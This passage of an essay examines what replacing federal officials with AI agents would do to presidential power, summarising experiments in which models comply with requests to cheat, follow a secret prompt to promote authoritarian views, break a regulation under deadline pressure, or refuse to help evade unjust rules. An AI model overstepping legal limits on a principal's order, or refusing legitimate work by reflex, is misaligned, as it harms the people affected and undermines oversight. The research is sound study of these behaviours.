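All of this is theory, without data on any government, and the turning point depends on the shape of the curves. Peterson concedes that the turning point may disappear if more precise rules shrink the contested area fast enough. The basic version also treats review points as independent, although agencies often share software. Peterson thinks sharing makes a large system more dangerous, because a trick that works in one agency may work in others. But if agencies share defenses, a trick that fails once may fail everywhere, so a leader would find fewer openings and gain more from each.

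Peterson's comparison with human officials bears directly on Neustadt's account of persuasion. A leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency quietly against his opponents must persuade many officers to read the rules selectively and give consistent reasons, and any of them may refuse or leak. If a model does the review, he only needs to find wording that it will approve. A human reviewer who sees the tenth version of the same memo may become suspicious and alert someone, but software will assess that version like the first unless its designers programmed it to track resubmissions.

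### Learning, effort and exposure

The first illustration assumes the official already knows w. In Gailmard and Patty's model, she must choose to learn it. Some officials are "zealots", who care about policy, and others are "slackers", who care only about material rewards. Learning takes effort, and much of what officials learn, such as how an agency's records work, is worth little in another job. Only zealots make the effort, and only if they expect to keep their posts and have enough discretion to move policy their way. So "neutral competence", the old civil service ideal of an expert who faithfully serves any government, never appears in their model. An accurate AI agent with no policy lean would come close to it, which is the best theoretical argument for using one.

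The threat of replacement affects officials before any agent is ready. Suppose learning local conditions, w, lowers the official's payoff by 0.5, and she can act as she chooses for two years. Knowing w raises her payoff by 1/3 each year, so learning is worthwhile if she stays for both. If she thinks she will more likely than not lose her post after the first year, it is no longer worthwhile. She then aims at c without knowing w, and the president's loss is c² + 1/3, which is larger than under a blind order. A president who used the threat of easy replacement to win arguments could end up with officials who know less and an AI agent that cannot yet do the work.

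Reduced effort can also offset the gain in the second illustration. The manager who could once demand 30 and can now demand 5 may obey the order but do only what it literally requires. If her extra work was worth 20 to the president, he saves 25 in concessions but loses 20 in work. An AI agent's effort doesn't depend on goodwill, so this loss lasts only as long as he still depends on her.

None of the three illustrations includes the president's fear of exposure, which affects which orders he gives. Suppose a secret and improper order must go through 20 people, each with a 2 percent chance of telling a reporter. The chance of a leak is 33 percent. If agents that tell nobody replace 15 of those people, the chance falls below 10 percent. A president who would accept the second risk but not the first would never have given the order to a human department, so it would not appear in any count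 of orders that officials blocked.

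## Five sources of officials' bargaining power and what AI agents do to each

Federal officials who resist orders draw on five main sources of bargaining power: discretion (including how long they take), expertise, reputation, control of information, and conscience, which the law backs with duties and penalties. What a president would gain by replacing officials with AI agents depends partly on how much officials resist now, and nobody counts how often they refuse or stall orders.

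### How much resistance there is to lose

Governments design their civil services to produce obedience. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) describe this as an exchange in which officials give up much of their freedom to act on their convictions and in return get secure jobs and little personal blame for decisions that follow the rules.

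The sociologist Max Weber thought this made officials useful to almost anyone. He wrote in *Bureaucracy*, in the early twentieth century, that an enemy who occupies a country only has to replace the top officials, and the rest keep working. Otto von Bismarck spent years making his fellow ministers depend on him, and was surprised when they carried on without him after he resigned.

Modern American data mostly support Weber. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and identified the party of almost two million employees. Political appointees, who held about 0.24 percent of positions, changed with the president. About 80 percent were Democrats under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, and about 30 percent under George W. Bush and Donald Trump. The party balance of the career service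 hardly moved. Civil servants from the losing party did not leave in larger numbers, apart from some senior executives at the end of Obama's presidency, and their pay did not suffer. In the working-paper version, the same researchers (2021) reported that Democrats were the largest group of civil servants and that their lead grew with seniority. Every president therefore inherits many people who voted for someone else, and Republican presidents inherit more of them.

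To find out whether this affects their work, Spenkuch and colleagues examined 1.08 million contracts that about 15,000 procurement officers handled between 2004 and 2019. They compared each officer's record under presidents of the officer's own party and of the other party. Under the other party's president, cost overruns were higher by about 1 percent of the contract's initial value, or about $11,000 on a $1 million contract, against an average overrun of $186,000. The effect was concentrated in contracts of $25,000 or more, where an officer's effort matters most. The officers' workloads and careers did not change. In surveys, employees reported less effort and weaker attachment to their agency's mission when the other party held the White House, which suggests a loss of morale.

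So disagreement has a small but measurable cost, and the disagreement looks more like fading enthusiasm than defiance. An AI agent with no morale to lose could save a president at most that 1 percent. But contracts for work such as roof repairs don't test officials' convictions. The data also leave out defense contracts and the names of law enforcement officers, and soldiers and police are among the officials whose refusals would matter most.

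Spenkuch and colleagues note that during Trump's first term, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency reportedly refused to comply with the rollback of environmental rules, leaked confidential information or left the agency. Such acts are probably rare, but most of the bargaining power that AI agents could take from officials is in these contested cases.

### Discretion

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) argues that the everyday decisions of public employees who deal directly with citizens, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, add up to the government's actual policy. No rule covers every case, managers cannot watch every encounter, and firing someone is slow and expensive. A worker who dislikes a supervisor can therefore do the minimum, or follow the rules so rigidly that the supervisor looks foolish. Police officers who dislike their captain, for example, can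 stop making vice arrests, or write a ticket for every parking offense until the public complains. Managers therefore tend to respect workers' preferences in exchange for good performance. Neustadt described the same kind of bargain at the top of the government.

Officials can use their discretion to defeat a rule written to remove it. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects, told staff to offer each applicant places only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Many employees objected to sending people where they did not want to live, and they worried most about the elderly white tenants whom the authority had traditionally favored. They interpreted the exceptions generously for applicants they liked and told them how to qualify as emergencies. Files went missing, so staff could help a favored applicant by finding the right one.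 Project managers did not report vacancies, or showed unwanted applicants only the worst apartments, and the integration plan failed.

Lipsky's other examples are more sympathetic. Doctors at Veterans Administration hospitals were not allowed to treat outpatients unless they expected to admit them, so they listed many patients who never entered the hospital as awaiting admission. When the agency allowed outpatient care, the waiting list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months.

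Presidents face the same problem on a larger scale. From 2010 the Obama administration repeatedly told Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to focus on people who posed a threat rather than pursue every unauthorized immigrant equally. Rabin wrote in *Victims or Criminals?* that observers widely considered the effort a failure. The American Immigration Council's *AILA-AIC Survey Reveals ICE Officials' Sporadic Exercise of Prosecutorial Discretion* (2011) covered all 28 ICE offices and found that most had not implemented headquarters' memos. Over a year and a half, less than 7 percent of immigration court cases ended through prosecutorial discretion, according to a Syracuse University data project's analysis reported by the Latin Times.

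The evidence is mixed. Two groups that represent immigrants or their lawyers ran the survey, and the court figure does not show how many cases met the new criteria. A lawyer in Atlanta told ProPublica that under Obama he could get "virtually anything" closed in court. ProPublica added that the administration took until 2014 to write a memo that substantially reduced arrests, and that an outsider often cannot tell whether an officer is violating a policy or using discretion. The resistance seems to have been stronger in arrests than in court. *Zealous Administration* (Knowles and Heeren 2020) treats the deportation agencies as an example of a culture strong enough to mute the influence of the president, courts and public opinion. In this case officials' discretion made government harsher than the president wanted.

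AI agents would remove most of frontline officials' discretion. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, point out that discretion is now spread across many people, most of whom outlast any president. They argue, as Rozenshtein does, that one instruction could redirect an automated agency. With AI agents, Obama's memo would have taken effect in all 28 offices on the same day, and so would Trump's 2017 decision to rescind it.

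But the memo would not have covered everything an agent needed to know. Someone would still have had to decide whether a ten-year-old conviction for drunk driving made a person a threat, and what to do when a record was missing. Thousands of officers used to answer such questions differently. With AI agents, the few people who configure the system would answer them once, so the discretion would pass to them, much as it would to the people who train Rozenshtein's model of the president. They could bargain with it by telling the White House that a change would take six months, and few people there could contradict them. But a president could choose such a small group for its loyalty far more easily than a whole agency.

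The company that supplies the model would also gain discretion. Schneier and Sanders warn that a supplier can change a model's biases without outsiders noticing. They do not expect suppliers to restrain a president, because companies are vulnerable to political pressure and have an interest in winning his favor.

The people who supply the facts would keep some discretion. An AI agent assigning apartments in Boston would not lose files or coach its favorite applicants, but it could not offer an apartment that a project manager had failed to report.

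### Expertise

Weber thought any political leader faces trained officials as a "dilettante" faces an expert. If an official says a plan will break the law or take two years, the leader often cannot tell whether this is true, so changing the plan may be easier than testing the claim.

Weber's example is Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia, who issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom. According to Weber, they came to nothing because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber added that an absolute monarch is in one way weaker than a constitutional one, because without a parliament he hears no public criticism of his officials and learns what is happening only from them.

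Rulers tried to solve this by setting experts against each other. Weber describes councils in which several specialists gave their opinions in front of the ruler, so that he could form his own view and no single adviser could push him into a decision. These councils were slow, so rulers gave them up when they needed quick decisions.

An AI agent does not hold back its knowledge to win a concession. If the president asked how to end 1,000 leases by December, it would give him the best plan it could produce, even if the plan was bad for farmers. That removes one of the main reasons presidents have had to bargain with specialists, and it is probably the largest legitimate gain in the proposal.

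The president would still not know whether the answer was right. An agent that wrongly reports that the law forbids ending a lease before March has the same effect on the plan as an official who invents the obstacle. The president could easily recreate Weber's council by asking five models instead of one. That would help if the models had different weaknesses, but if they had learned from the same material or relied on the same outdated lease database, all five could give the same wrong answer.

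Expertise would therefore give bargaining power to the people who can check the agents' answers. Schmitz and Bryson make it a condition of using AI in government that the people who work with a system can verify that it functions correctly. A department that kept two property lawyers to check the agents' work would depend heavily on both. If it kept none, it would have no lawyers to bargain with, but also nobody to catch the agents' mistakes.

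Weber also rejected the idea that being indispensable makes a group powerful, because slaves were indispensable wherever they did most of the work, yet had no power. An AI workforce could likewise be indispensable without having power. Specialists have bargaining power when they can withhold something the leader needs.

### Reputation

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter studied how reputation protects officials, first in the Post Office and Department of Agriculture of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and later in the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. He argued that an agency gains independence when many different groups outside government believe that it does its job well, and better than anyone else could. A politician who overrules the agency then offends all those groups.

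The FDA used such a reputation in 2020. In September it wanted to issue guidance telling makers of Covid-19 vaccines to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the last dose before asking for emergency approval. The guidance would make approval before the November election very unlikely, and the White House held it up. Nine drug companies had already promised publicly not to seek approval until large trials had shown their vaccines to be safe and effective. On October 6 the FDA published the two-month standard in papers for its outside advisers. The White House then let the guidance through, though Trump called it a "political hit job".

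The president had legal authority over the FDA, but he needed people to take the vaccine and could not order them to trust it. The agency's scientists could damage that trust by objecting in public. Reputation did not protect everyone that year. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disagreed with the administration's public messages on the pandemic, and Spenkuch and colleagues recall that Michael Caputo, a spokesman for the health department, accused the agency of harboring a "resistance unit".

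An AI agent has no reputation to protect, so if agents had written the vaccine guidance, the White House could have had a two-week standard within minutes, with no objection from the author. The president's reputation would also matter less inside the government. The presidents Neustadt studied had to show that they kept their bargains and punished people who crossed them, because officials remembered. AI agents would treat presidents the same whether or not those presidents had kept their promises.

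The FDA would still have a reputation, and so would the companies and doctors who depend on it. A drug company benefits from FDA approval because doctors trust it. If doctors learned that software now approved whatever the president wanted, approval would be worth less to the company, giving it a reason to complain. Doctors could also advise patients to wait before taking new drugs. Companies and doctors would take over some of the scientists' bargaining power, though they would know less about what happened inside the agency and often learn of it later.

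This protection works only when the government needs outsiders to believe something. A vaccine campaign depends on trust, but a deportation does not, and the Department of Agriculture can close a farm office even if farmers think it chose badly.

### Control of information

Officials can keep information from outsiders. Weber called the official secret the bureaucracy's own invention, and he thought officials prefer a badly informed parliament because it is weak. Officials can also give information to a reporter, a congressional committee or an inspector general, the internal watchdog that most large agencies have. A leader who expects a leak may soften an order or never give it.

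O'Keefe and colleagues list scandals that came to light because employees or officers spoke up, including the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. The information became public by a different route in each case.

In March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam, and the Army announced a victory over enemy fighters. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, reported the killings at the time, but his superiors did not act properly on his report. The story came out because soldiers who had been there told Ronald Ridenhour, who had not, and in 1969 he wrote to members of Congress and the Pentagon. His letter led to an investigation, and the reporter Seymour Hersh published the story that November.

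The Pentagon Papers were the Defense Department's secret history, about 7,000 pages long, of its own decisions about Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study, photocopied it and gave it to newspapers. The *New York Times* began publishing it in June 1971, and the Supreme Court refused to stop publication.

At Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq, American guards photographed each other abusing prisoners. In January 2004 another soldier, Joseph Darby, gave the pictures to Army investigators, and the press published some of them that spring.

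All three disclosures came too late to stop the conduct they exposed. They give officials bargaining power mainly in later decisions, when a leader or commander remembers what happened and wonders who in the room might talk. Each disclosure required someone who knew about the conduct and was willing to reveal it, and two also required a record.

AI agents would replace most of the people who could expose wrongdoing. Ridenhour learned about My Lai from friends, and AI agents do not share information that way. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agencies to build their systems to protect government secrets, so by default the systems will not report wrongdoing to outsiders. They also think this tempts officials to give their most controversial work to AI.

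The records might survive and even improve. An agent can log every file it opened and every instruction it received, so a committee investigating the farm-office closures could read who had asked for what, which would be better evidence than a lease clerk's memory. But someone has to decide to keep the log. Schmitz and Bryson point out that nothing about a digital system ensures that it produces the records accountability requires, or stores them so that nobody can alter them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, imagine an AI system at the tax agency that picks the president's opponents for audits and leaves no record of a conscious decision to do so, in which case nobody would have anything to leak. O'Keefe and colleagues add that agents acting online might hide that they work for the government, and then a victim would not know whom to accuse.

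The power to disclose would pass to the people who maintain the systems. Edward Snowden, who revealed the National Security Agency's surveillance programs in 2013, was a contractor with a system administrator's access, and he copied a huge number of files. If AI agents kept full logs of a department's work, one administrator could expose more than Daniel Ellsberg did by photocopying the Pentagon Papers, and could also delete the logs. A president worried about leaks would therefore have fewer people to watch, but each could do far more harm.

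Better design could reopen the routes to Congress and inspectors general that automation closes. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a government system could report abuses to Congress automatically or answer its subpoenas without waiting for an official, and whether AI tools could give human employees an anonymous, untraceable way to contact inspectors general. These are research questions that an administration that wanted secrecy would have no reason to pursue, so Congress would have to require such features, probably before the systems were in use.

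### Conscience, legal duty and liability

Some officials refuse an order because they think it is wrong, even when they will lose their jobs for it. Federal law makes this easier by generally forbidding agencies to punish employees for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. Officials who obey such an order can also be punished. Soldiers must refuse plainly illegal orders, and in 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder at My Lai although he said he had been following orders.

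The threat of prosecution matters more for subordinates than for the president. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that a president could now order Seal Team Six, a Navy commando unit, to kill a political rival and not face charges. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan reply that the commandos would still have a duty to refuse, and quote Goldsmith's view that criminal sanctions for subordinates are "a very powerful check" on the executive branch.

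The legal protection has weak points. A president can pardon federal crimes, so an official who trusts him to do so has less to fear from a later administration, though a pardon does not cover state crimes. The protection against retaliation depends on the people who enforce it. In February 2025 Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, who led the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that investigates whistleblowers' complaints. Weber noticed that officials who can afford to lose their jobs are most able to defy a ruler. A senior prosecutor who resigns can usually join a law firm, while a lease clerk with a mortgage may obey an order that disgusts her.

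Resignation is the most visible way officials turn conscience into bargaining power. In October 1973 Richard Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who had demanded the White House tapes in the Watergate investigation. Attorney General Elliot Richardson had promised the Senate to protect Cox's independence, and he resigned rather than fire him. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, the next in line, carried out the order the same evening, a Saturday, and the press called the episode the Saturday Night Massacre.

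In February 2025 Emil Bove, then the acting deputy attorney general, ordered federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York, partly on the grounds that the case kept Adams from helping with immigration enforcement. Danielle Sassoon, the acting U.S. attorney in Manhattan, resigned, writing that the arrangement looked like an exchange of favors, which Adams's lawyer denied. Several other prosecutors in New York and Washington also resigned. Bove then found lawyers in Washington to sign the request with him.

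The resignations did not block either order, since each needed only one person willing to carry it out. But they alerted the public and the judge that something was wrong, and neither president got everything he wanted. The public reaction in 1973 was so strong that Nixon agreed within days to hand over the tapes Cox had demanded, and within two weeks the Justice Department had a new special prosecutor. In the Adams case, the department had asked to keep the right to bring the charges again. Adams escaped a trial, but Judge Dale Ho dismissed the charges permanently in April 2025 so that the government could not hold them over the mayor. He wrote that everything about the matter "smacks of a bargain".

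An AI agent asked to draft the request to drop the charges would, by default, have drafted it, and a judge would have had no resignation letter to read. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call agents that serve a leader without legal limits "AI henchmen". Such agents have no innate fear of punishment and might break the law more competently than people. Schmitz and Bryson argue that, in general, only someone who responds to penalties can be held responsible.

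Human officials also differ from one another. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who thinks a public service is stable partly because its members have different moral dispositions. A rigid official, a sympathetic one and a suspicious one in the same office correct each other's errors, and one of them may question an instruction the others accept. Using a single AI system in every post would remove that variety.

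Conscience and liability would remain, because someone must still give the agent its orders. An official who used an AI agent to break into a rival's computer would be as guilty as one who did it by hand. But only a handful of people would carry this risk, and the president could pick them for loyalty and promise them pardons. Schmitz and Bryson call arrangements in which nobody ends up responsible "ethics sinks" and argue that they come from design decisions, not from AI itself. An agency can require a named official to approve every action above a certain level of seriousness. That official would have a conscience and something to lose, and so could refuse.

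Court filings already work somewhat like this. In the Adams case, Bove needed lawyers' signatures on the request rather than help drafting it, and no software could have supplied those signatures. Developers can also train a model to refuse illegal orders, which gives whoever controls the training some of the influence that officials now have through acting on their consciences.

The loss might also be smaller than the number of replaced officials suggests. Agencies can most easily automate routine work, and the people who do it seldom face an order worth resigning over. Richardson and Sassoon held posts that would be among the last software could fill. My Lai is the strongest evidence against this, since the letter that led to the investigation came from Ridenhour, a former soldier who had never held a senior post.

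### Where each source of power goes

| Source | How people use it | What AI agents do by default | Where it reappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Interpret rules and exceptions their own way, work slowly or too literally, and trade good performance for concessions | Apply one set of instructions to every case at once | People who configure the system, the company that supplies the model, and staff who report the facts |
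| Expertise | Tell a leader that a plan is illegal or impractical when he cannot check | Share what they know without asking for anything, but make mistakes the leader cannot see | Specialists who can test the answers, if the agency keeps any |
| Reputation | Object in public, so that overruling them costs the leader trust | Have no name or career to protect | The agency, and the companies, doctors and others who rely on its judgment |
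| Control of information | Withhold it, or give it to reporters, Congress or inspectors general | Keep secrets, and leave logs only if someone requires them | Administrators with access to the logs, and investigators who can demand them |
| Conscience, legal duty and liability | Refuse or resign, with some legal protection, or hold back for fear of later prosecution | Obey without fear of punishment, unless developers have trained them to refuse | Officials who give the orders or must sign for them, and whoever controls the model's training |

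## Experiments comparing how people and AI models respond to improper instructions

The idea that AI agents would obey where officials refuse has so far rested on reasoning about incentives. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested it by giving the same improper instructions to people and to AI models. They ran 13 experiments, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the paper puts the number of participants at more than 8,000.

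### Cheating on request

In the basic task, participants privately watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest report earned about 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. In the main comparison, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language telling an agent how to report the rolls for them. Each wrote for both a human agent and a machine. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted.

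People and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96 percent of the time. When instructions asked for full cheating, such as "please cheat for the maximum", GPT-4 complied with 93 percent of them and people with 42 percent, even though refusing cost people money. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for machines and GPT-4 received those meant for people, so the wording did not explain it. Only about a quarter of all the instructions asked for any cheating, so this comparison uses a minority of them.

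In the second task, which was closer to ordinary life, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. A false declaration therefore took money from a charity that most of them said they supported. People complied with 26 percent of the instructions to declare nothing, and GPT-4 complied with 61 percent. Köbis and colleagues repeated both tasks with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Across the four models, compliance with instructions to cheat fully was about 95 percent on the die rolls and 60 percent on the tax, compared with roughly 40 and 25 percent for people. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

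If an improper order had to pass through five people who each independently complied 42 percent of the time, it would get through about 1.3 percent of the time. With GPT-4 in all five posts, it would get through about 70 percent of the time if the model's refusals at each post were independent, and about 93 percent if all five copies refused the same orders.

Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings meant to stop the models from cheating: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting die rolls. They placed each warning either at the end of the user's instruction or in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets from whoever runs it. Most of the warnings reduced cheating without eliminating it. The flat prohibition at the end of the user's instruction worked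 best in both tasks. On the die rolls, GPT-4 usually refused to cheat after any warning, but the warnings worked less well on the three newer models. Köbis and colleagues suspect that developers put more emphasis on pleasing users when training the newer models, though they could not confirm it.

This suggests that a general instruction to behave properly may not make an AI agent act like a conscientious official. The message that worked named the exact misconduct, and nobody can list in advance every improper thing a president might want. It also worked best inside the order itself. The researchers' software added it automatically, and an agency's software could do the same, but whoever controlled that software could remove it.

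### Asking for a result without naming the method

Köbis and colleagues also studied the people giving the orders. They randomly assigned 597 participants to four ways of reporting their die rolls:

| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told a machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data, honest or dishonest, to train a machine | About 50% |
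| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to use the machine. About half did, whichever method they were given, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first experiment.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral burden of cheating, including the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule that turns every two into a six has to spell out the lie, while turning a dial toward profit can produce the same money without anyone stating it. Part of the drop may come from the dial's intermediate settings, which allowed partial cheating, but the main results also held when the researchers measured how much people cheated instead of how many did.

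Participants who wrote to an agent in ordinary language asked for about as much cheating as those who wrote explicit rules. On the die rolls, there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from people. On the tax task, they intended machines to declare slightly less income than people, 83 percent compared with 85 percent. A president who typed explicit orders to AI agents might therefore demand little more misconduct from them than from staff. The larger risk is in giving a system a target and letting it work out the method.

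If the president told the Social Security Administration to cut disability spending by a fifth without saying how, a human administrator would probably ask which claims to refuse and on what legal grounds. She might want the answer in writing, because a court could later ask her the same questions. An AI agent given the same target might come up with an unlawful method that the president never asked for. In Neustadt's account, unclear orders are weak because subordinates fill the gaps with their own preferences. If software fills the gaps with whatever reaches the target, a vague order may serve the president better than a clear one.

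Something similar has happened in business. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-sharing algorithm, set to maximize profit, that urged drivers to move elsewhere to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. Rozenshtein's proposed model of the president would need even less instruction, since it would act on wishes the president had never stated.

Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. But a record that someone set a dial toward profit is weaker evidence than a written instruction to lie. In a further experiment, participants chose agents after seeing how each had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

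### Newer models and requests for power

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) later tested much newer models on requests closer to politics, although without a human group for comparison. They sent 576 requests for help in shifting power to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. In each request, the user wanted to gain power at nobody's expense, make another party lose power, or take another party's power for himself. A further 192 requests shifted no power but touched on subjects that models often refuse, such as dark fiction.

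The models refused 3 percent of requests for harmless gain, 15 percent of requests to weaken someone else and 24 percent of power grabs, and the order was the same for every model. They refused 14 percent of grabs that would take power from one person and 41 percent of those that would take it from a whole society. Models were also somewhat more likely to refuse users who already held a dominant position, which would include a president, but this effect was clear only when the researchers pooled all the power-shifting requests.

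On these figures, a leader seeking power over a whole society would still get help about six times out of ten. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1 percent to 35 percent across the models, so the choice of supplier could decide whether a president's AI subordinates resisted at all. But refusal is a poor measure of whether a request is lawful. Martorell and colleagues left out illegal methods, and taking power from someone can be lawful, as when a challenger tries to unseat a governor. A president with a lawful plan to take over a failing program could meet the same refusals as one planning a coup.

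Each model answered a single message with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check on eight models, switching reasoning on made refusals less common. A leader who kept asking might also get more compliance than one who asked once.

The same researchers rewrote the requests so that the user claimed to be an AI agent, which roughly doubled the odds that a model would refuse to help shift power. In an automated department, many instructions would pass from one AI agent to another, so an order relayed by an agent might meet more resistance than the same order directly from the president. But Martorell and colleagues point out that this gives the relaying agent an incentive to claim to be human.

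Their basic test used a system prompt that described the models only as helpful assistants, but a government that wanted obedience would write a different prompt. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) gave 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States a system prompt telling them to promote authoritarian views secretly. They then checked whether the models agreed with statements from established questionnaires on authoritarian attitudes, such as the claim that a country needs law and order rather than more civil rights, and had them answer 1,000 realistic requests on political subjects.

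Without the prompt, every finished model gave authoritarian answers to fewer than 8 percent of the realistic requests. The prompt pushed 15 of the 17 models toward authoritarian views, and its effect on their answers to the realistic requests was very large. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to go along with the prompt, and the Russian model YandexGPT 5 Lite answered much as it had without it. A model's country of origin did not predict how authoritarian it was.

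Einwiller and colleagues measured what models write, and a model that praises submission to authority in an essay might still refuse to cancel a critic's passport. On the questionnaire statements, their software judges also caught only 38 percent of the authoritarian answers, an error the researchers corrected for statistically. Even so, a simple prompt produced a large change in most models. The two exceptions show that a model can withstand such instructions.

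### Rules that deserve disobedience

Models can also refuse people they should help. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 cases in which someone asks for help getting around a rule. In most of them, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from a body with no right to impose it, or allowed for a justified exception. In one case, the user was a journalist working under an authoritarian government's censorship. To avoid disputes over what counts as unjust, they dropped cases in which a political moderate would need persuading that the rule was wrong. They sent the rest to 18 model configurations from seven families.

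The models refused 75 percent of the requests for help evading bad rules. Many of these requests involved information that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system, but the models still refused 60 percent of the rest. In more than half of the cases, they discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, but they usually refused anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 11 percent of the requests. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent, but it also helped a third of the users who wanted to evade fair rules, compared with 4 percent for the models overall.

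These habits could restrain a president or protect him, depending on whose rule someone wants to evade. Most models would refuse to help him get around a statute, but they would probably also refuse to help an employee get around an improper presidential directive. The Veterans Administration doctors who listed outpatients as awaiting admission were evading a bad rule, and most of these models would have refused to help them. But the users in this experiment were private people in a chat, and the researchers gave the models no standing instructions about whom to serve.

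### A manager in a hurry

In an office, the rule is often part of the AI agent's standing instructions, and the boss is the one pushing the agent to break it. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up 12 models as purchasing agents in a simulated company and asked each to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state environmental regulation required purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with a particular certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and delivered in seven days, while an uncertified one charged $2,800, delivered in two days and offered better quality.

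Most models obeyed the regulation every time when it was worded as a command and they faced no competing pressure. Across the basic conditions, which varied the wording and the size of the fine, compliance ranged from 44 percent for the worst model to 90 percent for the best. Mentioning a small fine could lower compliance. Gemini 3 Flash went from full compliance to 34 percent when the instructions said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, apparently because it treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule instead of treating the rule as a prohibition.

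Okamoto and colleagues then worded the regulation neutrally and added pressure from inside the company. When a manager gave blanket permission to choose any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and enforcement level. A board policy of cutting costs reduced compliance to between 0 and 4 percent in five models, whatever the fine. An urgent deadline was the most effective pressure, reducing every model's compliance to 9 percent or less when the fine was small. When the researchers added an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked, only Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered completely.

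A claim of authority often worked less well than a deadline. When an employee said he knew the regulation and was making the decision himself, OpenAI's GPT-OSS chose a certified supplier 67 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent under the deadline. A president might therefore have to choose his words carefully even with AI agents. But he would not have to give anything in return, and wording that worked on one copy of a model would probably work on the others.

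The models also responded to news of other companies' punishments. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8 to 92 percent after it received news that a similar company had been fined. So news of enforcement can change what AI agents do even though they have no independent stake.

In 96 percent of the violations, the agent mentioned the regulation when explaining its choice. An inspector who read the explanations could find nearly all the violations, provided that the agency kept the explanations and gave the inspector access. The experiment was limited because toner is a minor purchase and the neutral wording left room to read the rule as optional. The researchers also chose mostly openly released models that companies might adapt, so the results are less informative about the most capable systems.

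### Orders that break the law of war

AI models often refuse the plainly illegal orders that soldiers must refuse. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, asked eight models for help that would violate the law of war. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which summarizes their results, the 322 prompts included requests for advice on targeting civilians or using banned weapons. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 98 percent.

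GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also complied with 98 percent of the requests to cheat fully on die rolls, though they refused almost every request in the other test. Developers have trained models much harder against helping with violence than against helping with petty fraud. A model's refusals depend heavily on what its training covered, whereas an official who refuses to falsify a tax return might be expected to refuse a war crime as well. *The Law-Following AI Framework* calls the models' refusals encouraging but fragile.

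Mavi and colleagues used openly criminal prompts, but military decisions are seldom presented that way. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests newer models on military decision-making. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8 percent of the prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 10 percent. Gemini's answers to the rest complied with the law 85 percent of the time. Across all the models tested, disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27 percent. Most violations happened because the model missed a legally relevant detail of the situation, so a model that refuses a direct request to bomb a hospital may still recommend a strike that hits one.

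Outside pressure to fix this is weak. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that the leading developers set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decisions. Refusal can also be trained out of a model, which is the subject of *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026).

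### How far the results apply to officials

These experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to improper instructions. Only the human agents in the die-roll and tax tasks received such instructions, and they differed from officials in several ways.

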